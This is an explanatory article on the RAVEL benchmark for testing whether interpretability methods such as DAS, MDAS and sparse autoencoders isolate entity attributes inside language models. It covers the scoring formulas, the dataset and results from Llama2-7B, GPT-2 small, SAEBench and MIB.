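# RAVEL: a causal test of whether interpretability methods isolate entity attributes

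## What RAVEL tests and how it scores a method

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a dataset and scoring method for interpretability research, which studies the internal states of neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. RAVEL tests whether a method can find the part of a language model that carries one property of a thing, such as a city's continent, separately from its other properties.

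A neuron in a neural network usually helps represent many concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, so they can't simply look up the "continent neuron". By 2023 several groups had proposed methods that translate the activity of many neurons into new units, each meant to represent a single concept. These methods should work better than selecting sets of neurons, but it was unclear whether they did because nobody had run them all on a common causal test. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to provide one.

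### Tokens, vectors and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Huang and colleagues ran their comparison on Meta's Llama2-7B, which splits "Paris" into pieces, the last being "is". Like most current language models, Llama2-7B is a transformer. It has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each of its 32 layers reads from these vectors and adds to them. The vector at the last token of a city's name probably holds much of the model's information about the city, so Huang and colleagues make their changes there.

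In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that reuses part of RAVEL, uses the word for any coordinate of any hidden vector, whatever computation produced it. A featurizer is a function, ideally invertible, that rewrites the vector in new coordinates. A feature is the set of new coordinates that the method under test identifies as encoding one attribute.

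A toy example shows why changing coordinates might help. Suppose a model had only two neurons, and its answer about a city's continent depended on their sum while its answer about the language depended on their difference. Copying either neuron from Tokyo to Paris would disturb both answers. A featurizer could instead rewrite the two neurons as their sum and difference. If the neuron values are (3, 1) for Paris and (2, 6) for Tokyo, the sums are 4 and 8 and the differences are 2 and −4. Combining Tokyo's sum with Paris's difference and applying the featurizer's inverse gives neuron values of (5, 3). Neither value matches Paris's or Tokyo's, but the model would answer with Tokyo's continent and Paris's language. Real featurizers do this in thousands of dimensions. Some rotate the vector, and others are sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite a vector as a few active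 features out of many.

### Four demands on a method

Huang and colleagues want an interpretability method to be faithful, causal and generalizable, and to isolate individual concepts. Every entity in the dataset has at least four attributes, so a researcher can test isolation by changing one and checking the rest. To test whether a method is causal, RAVEL scores it by editing the model's internal state and recording what the model then outputs. A classifier that can predict "Europe" from a vector shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Some entities and some prompts are held back from training to test whether the method generalizes.

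Faithfulness, meaning an accurate account of the model itself, is harder to link to one part of the design. There is no ground truth to check a method against, because nobody knows in advance how far a given model keeps two attributes apart. Huang and colleagues argue that a method has to track the model's real structure to do well. They then rank methods by disentanglement, assuming that the methods are faithful, but the score alone cannot confirm that assumption.

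### The dataset

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, gender, year of birth, country of birth, year of the award |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | pronunciation, definition, third-person singular, past tense |
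| Physical object | 563 | 60 | size, color, texture, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | industry, place of work, duties, gender bias |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* gives a sample record for Seattle: North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122, time zone America/Los_Angeles. Huang and colleagues chose the city attributes partly because some are more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone allows a good guess at the country without strictly implying it. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, but both are the same kind of number.

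RAVEL uses two kinds of prompts. An attribute prompt names an entity and leads the model to complete one of its attributes, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts imitate JSON files, and some put one or more solved examples before the question. An entity prompt mentions an entity without asking about any of its attributes. Huang and colleagues take these sentences from Wikipedia and give "Tokyo is a large city" as an illustration. Mueller and colleagues, who use the city questions, describe the Wikipedia sentences as the more challenging setting.

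RAVEL's data is split into training, development and test sets (50/25/25) in two ways. The Entity setting splits the entities, so a method is tested on entities that were not in its training data, in familiar prompts. The Context setting splits the prompt templates, so the entities are familiar and the wording is new. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the residual stream. In the Context setting, the classifiers were right at least 99% of the time on every attribute. In the Entity setting, accuracy was still 96% for continent, but it fell to 1% for laureates' birth years and to zero for the past tense of verbs. A classifier can evidently do well in the Context setting by memorizing each entity's label, without finding anything that encodes the attribute in general.

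Before testing a method, researchers cut the dataset down to facts that the model under study gets right. The aim is to explain why the model succeeds, and wrong answers would introduce biases that might favor one method over another. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates with the highest accuracy, which left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities. The model's accuracy on this reduced set was between 94.3% and 97.1%, depending on the entity type. The marking is lenient for some attributes. A latitude or longitude counts as correct within 2 degrees, and for open-ended attributes, such as the definition of a verb, they judged by hand whether the outputs were sensible.

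### One swap, step by step

The basic operation is the interchange intervention. It needs a base prompt, whose answer the researcher observes, and a source prompt, which supplies the replacement value. For example, a researcher could test a method's proposed feature for continent with "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source.

The researcher first runs the model on the source prompt, takes the vector at the last token of "Tokyo" in a chosen layer, and passes it through the featurizer. The researcher then runs the model on the base prompt, featurizes the vector at the last token of "Paris" in the same layer, and replaces the coordinates of the continent feature with Tokyo's values, leaving all other coordinates unchanged. The inverse featurizer turns the result back into an ordinary vector, and the model continues from there. Without the swap, the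 model would output "Europe". If the feature encodes the continent, the model should output "Asia".

In the second half of the test, the researcher makes the same swap of the continent feature while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The answer should stay "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the feature also encodes the language, and perhaps everything else about the city.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $x$ the base prompt, $x'$ the source prompt and $F$ the feature, and let $\tau$ pick out the token that the model predicts. The interchange intervention is

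$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F,x,x') = \tau\Big(\mathcal{M}_{F\leftarrow \mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'),F)}(x)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'),F)$ is the value of the feature when the model runs on the source prompt, and the subscript says that this value replaces the one the feature would otherwise have had. Many researchers know the operation as activation patching. Mueller and colleagues point out that this term is broader, since it also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. An interchange intervention only ever gives a feature a value that some actual input produces, whereas most conceivable edits would push the model into states that no input could bring about.

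### The three scores

Write $A$ for the target attribute, $\mathcal{A}$ for all the attributes of that entity type, $E$ for the base entity and $E'$ for the source entity, so that $A_{E'}$ is the source entity's value of $A$. The Cause score is the share of interventions that give the target attribute the source's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A,F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F,x,x') = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

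Here $x$ is a prompt that queries $A$. The match has to be exact: if the source is Tokyo and the answer moves from Europe to Africa, the intervention has failed. The Iso score (for isolation) uses prompts $x^*$ that query some other attribute $A^*$, and it is the share of interventions after which the base entity's value is still in place, averaged over all the other attributes:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A,F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\in\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F,x^*,x') = A^*_{E}\,\big]$$

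The Disentangle score is the plain average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A,F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A,F)+\mathrm{Iso}(A,F)\big]$$

An entity type's score is the mean Disentangle score over its attributes, and a method's overall score is the mean over the five entity types.

Because Iso is an average, it can hide a complete failure on one attribute. A country feature for cities might always change the country correctly and leave four of the other five attributes untouched, but always change the language too. Its Cause score would be 100 and its Iso score 80, so its Disentangle score would be 90 even though it does not separate country from language at all. A reader who cares about a particular pair of attributes needs the results for that pair. A perfect score may also be impossible, because if the model itself does not separate two attributes, no feature can score 100 on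 both Cause and Iso. Huang and colleagues regard evidence of such a pair as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge.

### What a score of 50 means

The scale has an awkward zero point. The arithmetic here follows from the formulas and does not come from Huang and colleagues. If a method proposes an empty feature, the swap copies nothing and every answer stays as it was. Iso is then near 100, Cause is near 0, and the Disentangle score is near 50. If the swap instead turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect, Cause is 100 and Iso is 0, and the average is again 50. Intermediate cases come out the same. An intervention that moves all attributes together on a share $p$ of the pairs, and moves none of them on the rest, scores

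$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p+(1-p)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A method that separates nothing gets about 50, and it can score much lower only by damaging the model's answers. Huang and colleagues measured a swap of the whole vector, which scored 40.5 in the Entity setting and 39.5 in the Context setting. This swap is the same whichever attribute is the target, so the shortfall from 50 implies that roughly a fifth of the answers matched neither the base entity nor the source entity. This is probably because one vector, at one token and one layer, does not hold everything the model has computed about Paris, so the edited model ends up with a mixture of information about the two entities.

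These figures change when the two entities share a value. With Paris as the base and Rome as the source, an empty swap leaves the answer at "Europe", which the formula counts as a success for Cause because Rome is also in Europe. A total swap between Paris and Marseille leaves the language at French, which counts as a success for Iso. The size of the effect depends on the attribute. RAVEL has 159 languages but only six continents, and physical objects have only two textures, so at least half of random pairs of objects would share a texture.

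Huang and colleagues do not say whether they drop such pairs, but one result suggests that they do for Cause. For the size of physical objects, which has four possible values, one method left the other attributes intact 98.0% of the time and had a Cause score of 2.0. If the pairs had been random, at least a quarter would have shared a size, and a method that changes so little should have succeeded on most of those.

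The version of RAVEL in MIB seems to keep them. Half of its test pairs query the target attribute, and the score is simple accuracy over all pairs, so an intervention that does nothing again scores about 50, plus whatever it gains from pairs that happen to share a value. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) swapped a random subspace, meaning a set of directions with no particular tie to any attribute. This scored 50 to 51 for country, 55 to 57 for language and 61 to 62 for continent. They don't explain the spread, but shared values would produce this order, since two random cities are far more likely to share a continent than a country. A score of 60 on this version is therefore a modest success for country but below what a random subspace achieves for continent.

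### What a new method needs

To test a new method on RAVEL, a researcher has to supply a featurizer, its inverse, and the coordinates to swap for each attribute. These three requirements match the paper's definitions, and in the project's README, preserved in a copy at Ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* (2024), they are slots to fill in a short piece of code. The researcher also has to choose where in the model to intervene. Huang and colleagues tried only the last token of the entity's name but expect the best methods to use other tokens as well.

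Converting the features back into the model's vector can introduce error. A rotation can be inverted exactly, apart from rounding, but a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original vector, so it loses some of what the model computed even when the swap itself is harmless. The larger this error, the less we can conclude about the original model from the result.

Each model under study also needs its own version of the dataset. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, had the model complete every prompt for the entities it used, then kept the 500 entities and 90 templates with the highest accuracy. Mueller and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, answered 70.5% of their city questions correctly and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B answered 66.5%, and they discarded the questions each model got wrong. Scores for two models are therefore based on somewhat different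 sets of facts, even when the method and attribute are the same.

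## The 2024 comparison on Llama2-7B and multi-task DAS

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods on Llama2-7B, five of which already existed. They made the other two by adding a second training goal to existing methods. The methods differ mainly in the information used to choose the featurizer and the coordinates: no labels, the correct attribute values, or the results of swaps.

### Methods trained without interventions

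Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream so that the first new coordinate captures as much as possible of the variation among the training vectors, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. PCA does not identify which coordinates encode an attribute, so Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from them, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. They defined the feature as the coordinates whose weights stay above a threshold.

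They chose the sparse autoencoder's features in the same way. The autoencoder turns a vector $\mathbf{n}$ of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 feature values $\mathbf{f}$ and then back into an approximation of the original:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(\mathbf{n}-b_2)+b_1\big), \qquad \mathbf{n}\approx W_2\mathbf{f}+b_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus the sum of the feature values, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. For each entity type, the training vectors came from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. Huang and colleagues list PCA and the autoencoder as unsupervised. This is true of the featurizers, but the classifier that picks the coordinates uses attribute labels.

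The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses labels from the start. It follows a method that Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, designed for removing a concept, such as gender, from a model's vectors. Training is a contest between a linear classifier $\theta$, which predicts the attribute, and a projection, which deletes $k$ directions from the vector to make the prediction as bad as possible:

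$$\min_{\theta}\max_{W}\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^{\top}(I-W^{\top}W)\,\mathbf{n}_x,\;A_{E_x}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{n}_x$ is the vector at the entity's last token in prompt $x$, $A_{E_x}$ is the correct attribute value, and the rows of $W$ are the $k$ directions, which are at right angles to each other. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the correct answer gets a high probability. The training finds the directions that linear classifiers most depend on. RLAP uses these directions as its feature and swaps them, whereas the original method deletes them. The training never checks what Llama2-7B outputs after a swap.

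### Methods trained on swaps

Differential binary masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS) do use the model's output. Each training example has a base prompt, a source prompt and the answer a correct swap would produce. Gradient descent adjusts the feature to make that answer more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual supervision.

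DBM leaves the neurons as they are and learns which ones to swap. Each neuron has a trainable number in the vector $\mathbf{m}$, and the vector that goes back into the model is

$$\big(1-\sigma(\mathbf{m}/T)\big)\circ\mathbf{n}_{\text{base}}+\sigma(\mathbf{m}/T)\circ\mathbf{n}_{\text{source}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Early in training, a neuron can take part of its value from each prompt. As the temperature $T$ falls, the fractions approach 0 or 1, so every neuron ends up either swapped or untouched. A penalty on $\mathbf{m}$ keeps the number of swapped neurons small.

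DAS looks for directions that may run across many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), using a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of them. Swapping one neuron's value can give the wrong answer, but undoing the rotation first makes the swaps work every time. In a larger test, they trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. DAS found directions that carried whether each pair matched with up to 100% success, while an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

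The original version of DAS learns a full rotation of the vector, which is expensive at 4,096 dimensions. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues learned only the $k$ directions that form the feature. With these directions as the rows of $W$, the swap is

$$\mathbf{n}_{\text{new}}=(I-W^{\top}W)\,\mathbf{n}_{\text{base}}+W^{\top}W\,\mathbf{n}_{\text{source}}$$

The first term is the base vector with everything along those directions removed, and the second puts in the source's values. DAS then minimizes

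$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F_A,x,x'),\,A_{E'}\big)$$

where $F_A$ is the feature for attribute $A$. In this formula II stands for the model's probabilities after the swap, and the loss is small when the source entity's value gets a high probability. Side effects cost nothing, so a subspace that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would be a perfectly good solution.

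Multi-task DAS (MDAS) adds a cost for side effects. For every other attribute $A^*$, training also includes swaps of the same feature on prompts $x^*$ that query $A^*$, where the correct answer is the base entity's own value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)=\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M},F_A,x^*,x'),\,A^*_{E}\big)$$

The full loss is the Cause loss plus the average of the Iso losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disentangle}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\in\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$$

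Multi-task DBM (MDBM) makes the same addition to DBM. The multi-task loss gives equal weight to changing the target attribute and preserving the other attributes, as the Disentangle score does. MDAS therefore trains on an objective close to the score used to rank the methods, although it is tested on new entities or templates.

### Results

Huang and colleagues made the swaps in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. For RLAP and the DAS methods, they tried features of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions. For the other methods, they varied the penalty that controls the feature's size. According to their appendix, they chose the settings on the development split and reported a single run on the test split. But their main text describes picking the highest test score across layers, which would slightly inflate the results.

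| Method | Supervision | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | labels, only to pick coordinates | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | labels, only to pick features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | swaps, with side effects penalized | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | swaps, with side effects penalized | 60.1 | 65.6 |

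MDAS scores highest in both settings, and methods trained on swaps mostly do better than the rest. Huang and colleagues find it unsurprising that more supervision brings higher scores. Small gaps in the table mean little, since a single run doesn't show how much a method's score would vary with retraining.

The absolute scores are less impressive than the ranking. An empty feature would score about 50, and in the Entity setting the autoencoder, RLAP, DBM and MDBM all score within four points of that. PCA does about as badly as replacing the whole vector. For most attributes, its best setting was the one that swapped the most coordinates, so it probably copied nearly everything that mattered about the source entity.

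### What multi-task training gains and loses

The average scores hide a large difference in what DAS and MDAS do. These are their results in the Entity setting:

| Entity type | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | DAS Disentangle | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso | MDAS Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 36.6 | 74.3 | 55.5 | 34.0 | 87.6 | 60.8 |
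| Verb | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 38.1 | 84.0 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 88.0 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 38.7 | 64.9 | 51.8 | 28.5 | 83.4 | 56.0 |

MDAS has a higher Iso score and a lower Cause score than DAS for every entity type. The gain in Iso outweighs the loss in Cause on cities, where Iso is 38.5 points higher and Cause is 15.9 points lower. Cities account for more than half of MDAS's overall lead over DAS in this setting. The two methods score the same overall on physical objects, and MDAS does worse on verbs.

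On verbs, DAS and MDAS both scored near 50 but failed in opposite ways. When the target was a verb's past tense, the DAS feature produced the source verb's past tense 92.0% of the time but left the other attributes intact only 11.9% of the time, so it more or less replaced one verb with another. The MDAS feature left the other attributes intact 88.4% of the time but changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases, so it did almost nothing. Verbs may be hard because the past tense, third-person form and pronunciation all depend on the word itself, and hardly any two verbs share a value that a feature could encode.

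In the Context setting, MDAS leads DAS by 8.3 points. More than half of that lead comes from Nobel laureates, where DAS scores 46.5 and MDAS scores 69.2. Verbs again show no gain (53.9 for DAS and 53.8 for MDAS). The claim that multi-task training isolates attributes better is well supported for cities and laureates, but less so for the dataset as a whole.

Each method shows a similar trade-off. When Huang and colleagues varied feature size from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions, larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. MDAS scored well with only about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes the best DAS and MDAS features had 512 or 2,048 dimensions, an eighth or half of the total.

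DAS is the better choice for someone who only wants to change the continent. Its continent feature changed the continent correctly in 86.4% of swaps on unfamiliar cities, compared with 69.2% for MDAS. But it preserved the other attributes only 67.3% of the time, compared with 92.1% for MDAS, so it is much weaker evidence that the model represents continents separately from other attributes.

### Why decoding an attribute is not enough

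Before RAVEL, a common way to look for a concept in a model was to train a classifier, called a probe. The probes that Huang and colleagues trained on the residual stream were almost perfect in the Context setting, yet RLAP, which builds its feature with such a probe, scored 50.9. The comparison is imperfect because the probe accuracies come from layer 7 and the city swaps took place in layer 16.

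At layer 7, the probe's accuracy on laureates' birth years in the Context setting rounds to 100%, but swapping RLAP's feature led the model to output the source laureate's birth year only 0.8% of the time. No other method got above 12.3%. A classifier can evidently read the birth year from the layer 7 vector, but the model probably relies on something else when it answers.

In other cases, the vector contains the information the model uses, but RLAP fails to find it. On unfamiliar cities, swapping RLAP's continent feature changed the continent in the model's answer 21.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for DAS at the same token and layer. The directions that help a classifier most are therefore not necessarily the ones that determine the model's answer.

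Memorization explains some of the near-perfect accuracy in the Context setting. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorize by replacing each word's part of speech with a random label. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on the random labels and 97.2% on the real parts of speech. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.8% on the random labels. They proposed judging a probe by the difference between its accuracy on the real and random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends this check.

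Passing that check would show that the model encodes a property, but not that it uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the internal states of BERT, an early Google language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

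*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to side effects. It studied sparse autoencoders on two small models, using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most autoencoder features correlated with only one of these four concepts, but raising a concept's best feature to five times its normal maximum often changed other concepts too. This intervention is rougher than RAVEL's, which only copies values that the model produces on a real prompt, and its effects were measured with a probe on the model's last layer instead of from the model's output. Still, both experiments suggest that changing a feature that seems specific to one concept can also affect others.

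### Attributes that resist separation

Some pairs of attributes stayed entangled whichever method Huang and colleagues used. A feature for a city's country also affected its language, and a feature for latitude also affected longitude. All five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, DAS, MDBM and MDAS) had trouble with the same pairs, despite their different training goals. This makes it more likely that the entanglement comes from Llama2-7B than from a fault in one method. Language and continent, however, can be separated.

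Features for most city attributes also affected continent and time zone, and the DAS feature for continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. This may be partly because most time zones in RAVEL begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so changing the model's answer for continent could also change the start of its answer for time zone. MDAS largely removed this effect.

Separation also depends on the layer. MDAS features for country from the early layers had low Cause scores because they did not carry over to unfamiliar cities. From layer 8 the Cause score was fairly high, and between layers 8 and 16 the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The Disentangle score peaked at layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model separates attributes gradually from layer to layer, but the evidence covers only one attribute of one entity type. They used layer 7 for the other four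 types, so the pattern may not be general.

It isn't obvious that changing a city's country in a model should leave its language unchanged. In the example *SAEBench* gives of success on RAVEL, the model places Paris in Japan after a swap but still gives French as the language spoken there. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, take almost the opposite view. Their benchmark tests methods that permanently change a fact in a model, and it counts an edit as incomplete if the facts that follow from it stay the same. If an edit moves Rome to France, the model should also give a different language for Rome and a different country for the Colosseum. Mor Geva is an author of both that paper and RAVEL.

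The two benchmarks have different aims, since someone editing a model wants its beliefs to remain consistent, while RAVEL is meant to reveal whether the model stores two facts separately. But RAVEL's scoring favors the answer that it does. Mueller and colleagues make this assumption explicit in MIB, where the ideal model has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language, and changing one affects only questions about that one.

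Suppose instead that a model stored a city's country and derived the continent and language from it when a prompt required them. Changing an accurate country feature would then change all three. Even if latitude, longitude and time zone stayed the same, the feature would get an Iso score of 60 and a Disentangle score of 80, losing 20 points despite matching how the model works.

Huang and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they treat a pair of attributes that cannot be separated as a finding about the model. They describe the changes within such pairs as seemingly unavoidable ripple effects, citing Cohen and colleagues. This is a good answer for studying a model but a less satisfactory one for ranking methods, because a method that correctly reveals a link between country and language can score lower than one that changes one without the other.

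The continent results suggest that Llama2-7B does not derive every attribute from the country in this way. If it derived a city's continent from its country after layer 16, changing the continent at that layer without changing the country should be very difficult, but MDAS often does it. The model may have retrieved both facts by then and stored them in partly separate directions. For country and language, the results don't show whether the model derives one from the other or stores them in overlapping directions.

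Huang and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the setting they tested. All the scores come from one model, and other methods might do better on a model with a different architecture or training. They changed only one vector at a time, although a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers, so a low Cause score may reflect the choice of vector as much as the method. They recommend building a version of RAVEL for a new model before choosing a method for it.

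## Sparse autoencoders tested with RAVEL since 2024

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the 2024 comparison scored slightly lower than an empty feature would, but this was weak evidence against SAEs in general. Huang and colleagues trained a small SAE for each entity type and picked its features with a linear classifier, which can miss the directions that matter, as it did with RLAP. An SAE might have contained a good continent feature that the classifier didn't select.

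Later tests instead used SAEs trained on general text, usually with far more features, and chose features by their effect on the model's output, using a trained mask like the one in DBM.

### Four public SAEs for GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. One SAE came from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The task was to change a city's country while preserving its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 small knows little geography, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five solved examples before each question and kept only the single-token cities that the model got right. This left 40 cities, or 1,600 pairs for each target attribute. To give the SAEs the best chance, they split the pairs rather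 than the cities between training and test. The results therefore don't cover cities unseen in training.

They compared the SAEs with two reference methods. The baseline was a mask trained on the model's ordinary neurons. If SAE features are better units than neurons, the same kind of mask should do better with them. The upper reference, which they call a skyline, was a version of DAS trained, like MDAS, both to change the target and to preserve the other attribute. These are the results at layer 1, in percent, with country as the target:

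| Features | Country changed | Continent preserved | Disentangle score | Correct answers after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE trained to preserve the model's output | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE trained to preserve output and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

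The DAS result shows that GPT-2 small represents country and continent separately in this vector, so entanglement in the model cannot explain the low SAE scores. The pattern was the same when continent was the target, with DAS scoring 96, neurons 72, the OpenAI SAE 73 and the other SAEs 45 to 57.

The neuron baseline probably barely separates country from continent, despite its score. The mask for country swapped 89% of the neurons, which changed nearly every country and left the continent correct in 46% of cases. The mask for continent swapped only 12%, which left nearly every country unchanged and produced the correct continent in 48% of cases. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, which seems likely with so few cities, swapping every neuron for country and none for continent would produce about the same figures. The OpenAI SAE does little better than the neurons at separating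 the two attributes.

The other three SAEs scored well below that level, partly because they damage the model's knowledge. Chaudhary and Geiger measured this damage by passing the vector through each SAE and back without swapping anything. At layer 1, the model then answered only 56% of the country prompts correctly with the Bloom SAE and 1% with one of the Apollo SAEs. The 1% result is puzzling because swaps of that SAE's features still produced the right country 86% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain it. Poor reconstruction doesn't fully account for the low scores, since at layer 5 the model still got 83% to 84% of the country prompts right with the Apollo SAEs, but both had a Disentangle score of 44.

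### Architecture, size and sparsity

*SAEBench* extended the test to a much larger collection of more than 200 SAEs, with seven designs and about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. RAVEL is one of its eight measures. Others cover how well an SAE reconstructs the model's vectors, how easily a language model can describe its features, and whether its features can be used to remove dangerous knowledge. Its RAVEL test uses the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. For each SAE, *SAEBench* trains a mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others, and computes the score on another 3,000.

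On Gemma-2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores and the original ReLU design had the worst. The features of a Matryoshka SAE form nested groups, like Russian dolls. Training requires each smaller group to approximate the activation vector on its own, so the smaller groups tend to learn general concepts, while the features added in larger groups capture the details.

This may help by reducing a problem called feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. Every Indian city is in Asia, so an active "India" feature makes a separate "Asia" feature redundant. The SAE can use one fewer feature by encoding the continent in "India" and leaving "Asia" off for Indian cities. *SAEBench* gives this pair as an example of absorption. In a RAVEL test, swapping such a country feature would also change the continent. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption and higher RAVEL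 scores, which is consistent with this explanation.

A later result counts against the idea that absorption causes the entanglement. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that discourages similar features from sharing one concept. The penalty reduced absorption in Batch TopK, a design that limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs, but the RAVEL score was comparable to that of the same design without the penalty. Either absorption accounts for little of the entanglement, or the mask can compensate for it, for example by selecting the continent feature together with the country features that absorbed it.

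In *SAEBench*, most SAE designs got worse at separating concepts as the number of features in their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs improved. The paper's detailed discussion of this trend concerns disentanglement measures other than RAVEL, so the trend is weaker evidence about RAVEL.

SAEs score higher on RAVEL when more than 400 features are active at once, whereas researchers normally use 20 to 200. Matryoshka SAEs often lose their advantage above 200. *SAEBench* suggests that very sparse SAEs score worse because they have to pack several concepts into each active feature. Yet sparsity is supposed to make features easier to interpret, and the same study found that people often do find sparser SAEs easier to understand.

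*SAEBench* combined MDAS with a trained mask to set an upper reference point, and got 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Batch TopK SAE that another group trained on the same model and scored with the same framework reached 0.72.

### MIB's baselines

Mueller and colleagues ran their version of RAVEL, which covers only the country, continent and language of cities, on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its accuracy measure is close to an average of Cause and Iso, which makes it similar but not identical to a Disentangle score.

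The MIB results aren't comparable with those from the 2024 comparison. In MIB, a method has to preserve two other attributes of a city instead of five, and the test seems to include pairs of cities that share a value. The choice of location also differs. Mueller and colleagues tried both the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and they report the average over layers as well as the best layer. The method they call DAS learns from questions about all three attributes, so it is closest to MDAS in the 2024 comparison.

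The table gives the average accuracy over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The scores for neurons, PCA and SAE features use a trained mask.

| Model and attribute | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma-2, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma-2, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
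| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

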